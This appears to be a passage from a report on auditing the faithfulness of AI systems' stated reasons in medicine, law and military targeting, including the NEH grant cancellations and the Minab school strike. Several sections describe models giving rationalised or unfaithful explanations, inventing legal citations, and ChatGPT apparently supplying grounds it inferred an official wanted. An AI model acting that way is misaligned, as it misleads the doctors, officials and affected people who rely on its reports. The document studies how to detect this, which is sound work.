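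Medical schools have long graded how trainees explain their decisions, and researchers are adapting their rubrics to language models. Jiang and colleagues review these rubrics, including IDEA, which scores a trainee's notes on four things: the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. In early studies, graders agreed only moderately, with reliability coefficients between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A revised version reached 0.84. That is good enough to be useful, but IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning, so a model that followed a referral letter and then wrote a tidy note could score full marks.

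Another tool, the Script Concordance Test, comes closer to a perturbation test. Test-takers judge how a new piece of information should change the probability of a diagnosis, and their answers are compared with those of an expert panel. McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such items to ten models. The models scored substantially lower than on conventional exams and too often chose the most extreme change in probability.

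Rubrics also reveal omissions that an overall score hides. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five deliberately difficult cases and weighted them by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. Five cases is a very small sample, but the results show why an auditor shouldn't let many small successes offset one dangerous omission.

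The same researchers propose their own rubric in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). Graders score seven domains from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnosis, the order of events over time, uncertainty, safety and communication. They flag safety-critical errors separately. The researchers haven't yet tested whether graders agree when using the rubric. They also state that a high score gives no information about the process inside the model, which needs a separate perturbation test.

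Some diagnostic systems make the grader's work easier by attaching sources to their reasoning. DeepRare, a research system for diagnosing rare diseases, links its reasoning steps to medical evidence that a doctor can look up. Experts who agree with such a chain confirm that the sources exist, are relevant and support the steps. This is valuable in rare diseases, where few doctors know the literature. But a system could also reach a diagnosis first and then find references to support it, and the experts would agree with those references too. To test whether the diagnosis depended on a cited source, an auditor could remove that source from the system's search results, or replace it with one that points to another disease, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Anyone comparing agreement figures should also ask whether the experts looked for evidence the system had left out, because a list of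 accurate references can omit the paper that contradicts them.

### When a doctor can review the basis

In the United States, the legal status of some medical software depends on whether a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that a 2016 law removed certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA regulates "device" decision support and treats the "non-device" kind as exempt.

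Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* summarises the four conditions software must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must support a professional's judgement instead of issuing commands. The professional must also be able to check its recommendations. In the wording reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

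The January 2026 guidance made this last condition easier to meet. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that a supplier may now summarise the software's general approach, as long as the summary is detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA also weighs how urgent the decision is. A doctor with seconds to act can't review much, however good the explanation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA considers how automated the software is as well.

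The amoxicillin case is close to one of the FDA's examples, in which software uses a patient's history to recommend a specific approved antibiotic for a professional to consider. Recommending a single drug doesn't quite fit the idea of offering options, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The hospital's model would fall outside the exemption if it analysed the child's X-ray itself instead of using a radiologist's report.

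When the software's reasons are readable but unfaithful, whether it meets the condition depends on what "basis" means. It can mean the medical case for the recommendation, which the paediatrician can review by comparing the five reasons with the chart, regardless of what happened inside the model. It can also mean whatever led the software to recommend amoxicillin. If that was the letter, she has carefully reviewed five reasons that weren't the basis. A summary of the general approach wouldn't help her, because it might accurately state that the model reads the chart and any letters and consults a guideline without showing which of them led to this recommendation.

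The first meaning fits the purpose of the law reasonably well, since a doctor who can justify the prescription from the chart isn't relying primarily on the software. But it assumes that she will check and will notice what the reasons leave out, and the trials with clinicians give little reason to expect that. The condition also depends on what the supplier intends the software to make possible, and as worded, it doesn't require the supplier to measure how many errors doctors catch.

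This gives suppliers an incentive to generate fluent reasons, because a system that gives no reasons fails the condition and faces regulation as a device. A system that gives fluent reasons has a better chance of avoiding regulation, even if the reasons had nothing to do with its answer. To address this, the FDA could ask suppliers who present generated text as the basis of a recommendation for perturbation results on cases like those the software will handle. A supplier could then report, for example, how often a referral letter changes the prescription without appearing in the reasons.

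The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI that does count as a device. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper in August to gather views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. Independence and severity are sensible measures of how much evidence to demand, but they don't show whether a device's stated reasons are the real ones.

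### What stands in the way

Doctors use knowledge they don't write down. A paediatrician may prescribe differently because a child looks listless, or because a parent seems unlikely to manage four doses a day. If nobody enters this in the chart, the model can't use it and no perturbation test can vary it. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model matched or exceeded doctors on written cases, but had none of the cues available at the bedside. An auditor who finds that a doctor rejected sound written advice should therefore ask the doctor why before counting the rejection as a mistake.

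Good doctors also disagree. *Critique of impure reason* describes much medical inference as abductive, meaning that it looks for the most likely explanation of what the doctor has observed. The same symptoms can fit more than one explanation. Doctors often have even more room to disagree about treatment, since two plans may be equally defensible. Of the two clinicians who worked with Xu and colleagues, one judged 17% of the changed answers harmful and the other 33%. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking several specialists to list every acceptable plan before they see the model's recommendation, then failing the model only if its plan is on none of the lists.

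Wu and colleagues point out that patient records are long, fragmented and full of errors. A later entry may add to an earlier one or replace it. Suppose a child's chart lists a penicillin allergy in 2023, and a specialist's letter from 2025 reports that tests ruled it out. A model that used the letter would be right to recommend amoxicillin, but if it missed both entries, the same recommendation would be safe only by luck. An auditor can check by deleting the letter and leaving the allergy in place. If the model still recommends amoxicillin, it didn't take the allergy into account. This test works only if the letter reached the hospital's system.

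Outcomes arrive late and are hard to interpret. If a woman with atrial fibrillation takes an anticoagulant and has no stroke for five years, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented one. Comparing groups takes many patients. Suppose that 2% of patients have a stroke within a year when doctors follow one version of a model, and 3% when they follow another. With 500 patients in each group, a hospital would expect 10 strokes and 15, a gap that could easily be luck. By the time the hospital had enough patients to be sure, the developer might have replaced both versions.

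Patient privacy limits how these tests can be run. Deleting 20 diagnoses from a chart one at a time and running each edited version 20 times produces 400 copies of one child's medical history, all of which go to the developer's servers if the developer hosts the model. Removing names helps, but removing ages and dates would take away facts that the audit needs to vary. A hospital can avoid sending real records to the developer by running an open-weight model on its own machines or by using invented charts, though these tend to be tidier than real ones.

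Audit findings may no longer hold after a model is updated. Afolabi and colleagues list changes in performance after updates among the risks of medical language models, and their tests of position and hints show that models can become robust to one influence while remaining open to another. A hospital can keep a fixed set of invented charts, with and without misleading letters, wrong allergies and altered ages, and test each new version on them before it goes live. It should also add new cases regularly, because a model that passes the old ones may still fail on an untested kind of letter.

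## Auditing AI in courts and official decisions

A legal decision can be unlawful because of the reason behind it, even if a lawful reason was also available, whereas the right antibiotic works whatever the doctor's reason for choosing it. For example, a benefits office may refuse a claimant because she missed an interview, but not because of her religion. If her religion caused the refusal, the missed interview won't necessarily make it lawful. The claimant also needs to know the real reason to contest the refusal. If the office tells her that she missed an interview, she can prove that she attended, but she can't answer a caseworker's note that nobody mentions.

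An auditor has to establish different things depending on how people use the AI system. When a lawyer uses one to find precedents and draft an argument, the court can test the argument without knowing where it came from. When a party offers an AI system's output as evidence, such as a facial recognition match, the court needs to know whether the system is reliable. When an official relies on a system to decide someone's case, the court may have to find out the real reason for the decision.

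### Research and drafting

An advocate starts from the conclusion the client wants and looks for arguments to support it, so nobody expects a brief to record how the lawyer came to believe it. But the arguments must be sound, and the cases they cite must exist. In 2023, two New York lawyers faced a $5,000 fine over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. A search in a legal database would have shown within minutes that the case did not exist.

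Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI, and it listed several hundred by the end of 2025. The database covers only fabrications that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate. Courts have made similar mistakes. Two American federal judges withdrew error-ridden rulings in 2025 and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to draft them.

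Invented cases are the easiest errors to find. An auditor also has to check that a real case contains the quoted passage, supports the point, hasn't been overturned by a later ruling and binds the court in question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve legal documents before they answer. The answer was false or cited a source that didn't support it between 17% and 33% of the time, depending on the tool. A genuine citation can make such an error harder to catch, since a hurried lawyer may check only that the case exists. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, so the rates are probably out of date.

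A judge's draft has to meet a higher standard than a brief. If a judge signs a ruling that a model proposed, the model has influenced the outcome as well as the argument, and the parties can challenge only the reasons they can read.

### The humanities grants

An American lawsuit has produced an unusually full record of officials using a language model. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and the trial judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled for them on 7 May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes in detail how the officials chose which grants to cancel.

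NEH staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body President Trump created in 2025, then took over. Neither had any experience of administering grants or judging humanities projects. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox didn't define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

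| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Publishing all surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Digitising radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
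| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | It explores an event that affected Black civil rights |

The last reason at least names a subject that people commonly associate with DEI. The others are unsound on any ordinary meaning of the term. Fox's wording may have contributed, because almost anything can be related "at all" to culture or inclusion. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. This is a plausible conjecture, and an auditor could test it by giving the same version of the model the same descriptions with a neutrally worded question and a definition of DEI, then counting how many answers change. To find out whether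 race drove an answer, the auditor could change "Black" to "Norwegian" in the description of a community's history and run it again.

Fox also told ChatGPT to answer yes or no before giving its explanation. Unless he used a version that wrote out its reasoning first, the "rationale" column in the spreadsheet contained justifications for answers ChatGPT had already given.

Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, the NEH staff's review materials or the projects' websites. The government couldn't identify any case in which Fox had read one of ChatGPT's rationales, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

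The rationales helped one reviewer catch errors, but he had no power to correct them. Nobody had told Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he saw that some failed to show any connection with DEI. He emailed Fox to ask that those projects continue, while conceding that the decision belonged to Fox and Cavanaugh. They rejected his recommendation.

### Finding the real reasons

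The standard letter to grant holders cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the award. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE had made no findings about whether individual grant holders had complied, so a scholar who proved that she had met every condition would have rebutted a reason that played no part in the decision.

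The court didn't get the real reasons at first, either. The government produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them showed who had selected the grants, by what criteria or with what tools. McMahon ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned what Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had and hadn't read by questioning them under oath.

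Some evidence may be lost. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs accused all three men of conducting official business on the messaging app Signal without preserving the messages. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after a few days. An audit that started from the agency's official file would have missed these messages and the use of ChatGPT.

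Even the full record leaves some doubt about how much ChatGPT's answers mattered. McMahon found that 1,057 grants had lost their funding solely because of the DEI label. But DOGE's cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, so some 420 seem to have been listed without that label as the sole ground. Only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived, a rate below 3%. An NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to cancel any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI. Changing ChatGPT's answer from yes to no might therefore have saved very few grants, because they could easily have been cancelled for other reasons.

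### What the court decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the constitutional right to free speech, because officials singled out projects for their perceived viewpoint and for their association with the Biden administration. They violated equal protection, because officials used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel. DOGE also had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH grants.

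None of these grounds depends on a duty to make AI transparent. The same three objections would have applied if Fox had written every rationale himself, and DOGE would still have lacked authority even if ChatGPT's reasoning had been sound and faithful. The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires American agencies to give reasoned explanations. That claim was the closest to what an audit examines, but McMahon didn't decide it, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear it.

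McMahon's ruling does address responsibility for AI output. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

For the same reason, she could use ChatGPT's rationales as evidence of discrimination without knowing whether they were faithful. The court needed to know why the government had cancelled the grants, and Fox had adopted the rationales as his own. When lawyers asked him under oath why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he said that it focused on a single race. His testimony is evidence of his own reasons, but it can't show what made ChatGPT answer yes.

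The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but not to pay the grants immediately. On the day of the ruling, it wasn't clear whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The plaintiffs had already appealed McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims about closed offices and eliminated programmes. A hearing was set for 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*. As a trial court's decision, the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

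### AI output as evidence

On the day McMahon ruled, the committee that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence met in Washington to discuss AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains the gap the committee was trying to close. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, including any AI system the expert used. But a party might offer AI output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the program works. It isn't clear that Rule 702 covers this.

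The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to such output. The party offering it would have to establish that the output:

1. will help the judge or jury
2. is based on sufficient facts or data
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In the version the committee revised after public comment, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

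A draft note lists what judges should consider, and much of it would also help an auditor. Both would ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works, and whether its developers validated it in circumstances similar to the case.

The strength of a facial recognition match as evidence depends partly on how many faces the police searched. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. A false match is unlikely if the police compare a photograph with one suspect. But if they search a database of a million faces, they should expect about 100 false matches, so a match alone is weak evidence of identity.

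Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can still show reliability by having an expert explain how the system was trained and demonstrate, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Results can therefore replace an explanation of how the system works, as Konrad and colleagues propose for approving AI systems in general.

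Language models are hard to explain because people can't read their internal calculations as reasons. The note accounts for the difficulty poorly, attributing it to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". A language model in use normally doesn't reprogram itself. If a party had the model explain itself to the court, the party would still need independent evidence that the explanation was true.

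Public comments on an earlier draft were divided. Some commenters saw no present problem and wanted to wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The revised rule refers to artificial intelligence instead, but defines it as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human objectives, which could still cover a lot of ordinary software. Commenters also disagreed about whether to always require an expert. Unlike an AI system, an expert can be cross-examined, but a universal requirement would exclude output that good tests had already shown to be reliable.

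Rule 707 is still only a proposal. The committee decided on 7 May not to publish the revised text for another round of comment yet, and reported this to its parent committee for the June meeting. It planned to present the text to technology experts and lawyers at its autumn meeting, and to reconsider whether any new rule is needed.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law gives rights to people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 15, people subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

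In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand either.

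The word "actually" makes this close to a requirement of faithfulness. The court suggested meeting it by telling people how far different data about them would have led to a different result, which is a perturbation test. For example, a company could tell the customer that the check would have approved the contract if one unpaid bill hadn't been on file. If several items were each enough to cause the refusal, the company would also have to test combinations of items.

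Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are involved. This is a useful model for auditors because an outsider can examine the system closely while the customer receives only the part needed to contest the decision.

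The word "solely" weakens these rights. If an official reads the model's draft refusal and signs it, the office can argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Whether an official draws strongly on a model's drafts is partly a matter of evidence. An office whose officials approve 99.9% of the drafts would find it hard to claim that they decide independently, although a high approval rate could also mean that the drafts are good.

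Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies to most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those for public benefits. If an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, the person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it may have little practical effect before the Act's postponed rules for these systems apply in December 2027.

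An office could give a weak answer that seems to fit this wording by telling the claimant that a language model drafted the refusal, that an official approved it and that the main element was the missed interview. All of this could be true even if the model would have recommended payment without the caseworker's note. It is unsettled whether Article 86 requires the office to find that out. An office that runs the perturbation tests would be in a stronger position, because it could tell the claimant which facts had changed the outcome.

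### Vague terms, conflicting authorities and secrecy

Programmers can encode a rule about ages or deadlines, but many legal rules depend on words such as "reasonable" or "good cause". In the grants case, nobody first settled what "DEI" meant. McMahon cites one dictionary that defines it as values and policies for including people, among them those historically excluded, and another that defines it as the idea that all people should have equal rights. A project could meet one definition but not the other. Before testing a model, an auditor should have the officials write down what they mean by such terms and give examples of what does and doesn't qualify. The auditor can then check whether the model treats nearly identical cases alike.

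Legal authorities also conflict. McMahon first had to decide whether the grant holders were in the right court, because claims for money under a government contract belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court had split 4–1–4 in a 2025 order on medical research grants. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought a trial court probably couldn't hear challenges to the grant cancellations, but could hear a challenge to the policy behind them. The government relied on this order, but McMahon read Barrett's opinion as leaving room for claims based on the Constitution rather than on a contract, and went ahead with the case.

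A model could cite the same opinion accurately for either side. An auditor who marked one conclusion correct would be taking a position on a question that divided the Supreme Court. It makes more sense to fail a legal memo for leaving out the opposing authority, misstating what a court held or presenting an open question as settled. Lawyers who disagree about the outcome can often agree on those errors. The auditor could also have the model argue each side from the same documents. If it is equally confident both times, its confidence provides no information about the law.

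Secrecy may prevent the auditor from seeing the record. Privilege may protect lawyers' prompts, which can reveal their strategy. Judges deliberate in private, so a losing party generally can't obtain the drafts or rerun the model a judge consulted. In the grants case, the government also claimed privilege over documents, and the plaintiffs had to return to court to get them. Most people refused a benefit could never afford such litigation. An independent auditor with confidential access could test the system across many cases and publish only the results, much as the Court of Justice lets a court or an authority examine trade secrets.

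### Human judges also rationalise

It may seem unfair to expect a model's stated reasons to show what influenced its decision if judges' written reasons don't do so either. Researchers have tested whether judges' reasons do, using much the same method as they use on models. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave about 30 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They varied which side a weak precedent supported and whether the defendant was sympathetic, though sympathy for the defendant had no legal relevance.

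The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics. On this evidence, the judges failed a hint test. There were only about 15 judges for each defendant, so the gap amounts to about seven judges. An artificial case under time pressure also may not represent ordinary judging. The experiment is still good evidence that judges' reasons can omit an important influence.

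In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while the sympathetic portrayal didn't. If GPT-4o wrote that it had followed the precedent, that would explain its decisions more accurately than the judges' reasons explained theirs. However, one case isn't enough to show that its legal reasoning is generally faithful, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o. Also, following a weak precedent regardless of who the defendant is isn't always good judging.

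The objection works against anyone who would reject a model merely because its reasons are sometimes rationalisations, but it doesn't show that courts should stop asking for real reasons. Courts already demand real reasons from officials in some cases. McMahon cites a 2019 decision on the American census in which the Supreme Court required agencies to offer "genuine justifications" and rejected a contrived one. Judges are better protected from such inquiries, but they give reasons in public, and higher courts can correct them.

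There are also practical reasons to test a model more thoroughly than a person. Judges may differ in their biases, but a benefits office that uses one model repeats the same bias with every claimant. A model is also far easier to test. Spamann and Klöhn could show each judge only one version of the case, because a judge who had seen both would have guessed the purpose. An auditor can give a model the same claimant's file hundreds of times, with and without the caseworker's note, before the office sends the claimant a decision.

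## Auditing AI advice on targets and plans in defence

Someone in the armed forces has to check the reasons for a target recommendation before a strike, because the people inside the building don't know it is on a target list and no appeal can undo a strike. An investigator may also have to reconstruct those reasons later. A claimant who loses her benefit, by contrast, can read the decision and appeal against it. A target recommendation is also harder to audit than a benefits decision, because it may pass through several programs and several people before anyone approves it.

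### From a photograph to a strike

The following case is invented. An army is looking for ammunition depots near the front. In a nearby town, an aid organisation rents a warehouse and delivers flour from it in three green lorries that once belonged to the army.

1. A drone photographs the warehouse at 05:40, with the lorries outside.
2. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, gives the lorries a score of 0.81 for "military truck" and 0.17 for "civilian lorry".
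3. A data fusion program combines the photograph with a database entry from 2021 and an analyst's report from last month. Both describe the warehouse as an ammunition depot.
4. A ranking program multiplies the probability that each building is a depot by its military value, and lists every building that scores at least 3.
5. A language model summarises the entry for the commander. It writes that the warehouse is an active depot, that two intelligence sources confirm this, and that military trucks were outside this morning.
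6. The commander reads the summary and approves the strike four minutes later.

| Stage | What the army has to keep | How uncertainty gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | All the images with their times, including any the software didn't use | The photograph shows the warehouse at dawn, before people come for flour |
| Classifier | The version, and the scores for every category | A score of 0.81 becomes the label "military truck" |
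| Data fusion | Each source, its date and where its author got the information | Two reports look independent although one copies the other |
| Ranking | The formula, the values, the cut-off and the buildings just below it | One number hides whether a building is a likely depot or just an important one |
| Language model | The entry it received, its instructions, its version and its full text | "Probably a depot" becomes "an active depot" |
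| Commander | What was on the screen, what the commander opened or asked, and any legal advice | The log shows an approval but none of the commander's doubts |

The most serious mistake happens during data fusion. Suppose the photograph alone makes it 10% likely that the warehouse is a depot, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report calling a building a depot is six times as likely if the building really is one. The program treats the two reports as independent and calculates

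$$\frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 6 = 4,$$

which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. But the analyst had copied the description from the database, so the second report adds nothing. The odds should be $\frac{1}{9} \times 6 = \frac{2}{3}$, or 40%. If the military value is 5, the warehouse scores $0.80 \times 5 = 4$ and goes on the list. At 40% it would score 2 and stay off.

An investigator can discover this by removing the analyst's report and rerunning the fusion and ranking programs. Like the hospital's dose calculator, these programs should reproduce their original results if the army kept the inputs and software versions. Testing only the language model wouldn't help, because it wrote its summary after the ranking program had listed the warehouse. The reasons in the summary are fairly faithful, since the two reports did put the warehouse on the list, but they are unsound because there was only one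 source.

The classifier needs a separate check. A score of 0.81 means an 81% chance only if about 81% of the objects with that score turn out to be military trucks. Tests on photographs from another country may not show how well the classifier works where charities drive old army trucks.

### The school in Minab

A real strike seems to have gone wrong in a similar way. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about the causes comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg News.

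The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

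In the invented case, the fusion program's record would contain the mistake, but in Minab the correction never reached the targeting software, so a complete log of everything the software received might look faultless. An investigator would also have to search the systems that weren't connected to it.

American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. The Washington Post had reported in March that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the operation. But the New Indian Express points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

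Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to the Hindustan Times. The military could have tested before the war whether staff were right to expect such warnings, by giving the software old files with known contradictions, such as a barracks with a playground, and counting how many it flagged.

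The public still doesn't know whether Maven ranked the school, what score it gave or what the commander saw. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results remain unreleased. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, though it had been almost complete for months. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

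### Duties to test and duties to explain

Most of the public rules require armed forces to test a system or check a target, but they contain much less about explaining a particular decision afterwards.

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's official edition, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the treaty came into force in 1978, and 169 states had agreed to be bound by it by April 2010. The United States isn't one of them, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and reviews the legality of new weapons under its own rules.

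Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon in general, and whether target-ranking software counts as a weapon is debatable.

For each attack, Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose means that limit civilian harm, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. If there is doubt whether a building such as a school is contributing to military action, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't.

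*Principle of precautions*, a guide from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, explains that a greater risk to civilians generally calls for more care. But Queguiner notes in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the rules use flexible terms because some mistakes are inevitable. So a wrong strike isn't automatically unlawful. An investigator has to judge what was feasible with the information and time available. Without a record of the decision, that judgement depends largely on what people remember, and Article 57 doesn't explicitly require anyone to keep such a record.

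Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a person to do it, so a good enough system could. If they are right, the record would matter even more, because nobody could question the system under oath about how it did the analysis.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also adopts five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates.

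An auditor could use this principle to ask how the army built its fusion program, but the principle doesn't clearly entitle anyone to learn why the program listed a particular warehouse. Another clause comes closer to giving that right, because it requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. How much they must be able to audit and explain depends on what is "appropriate" given the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

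The directive may not apply to the warehouse list. It covers only weapon systems, including those that cue and prioritise targets for an operator. Separate planning software could therefore fall outside it, even though it would cover the same function in a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This seems sensible, because a bad list can misdirect any weapon.

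The directive requires rigorous tests of AI in weapon systems, including against enemies who adapt, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive doesn't cover the use and specific testing of AI. Weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected don't need that approval, even if software prioritised the targets.

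Outsiders can't easily tell how well these reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability.

The text may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions in the new version because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean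 different things.

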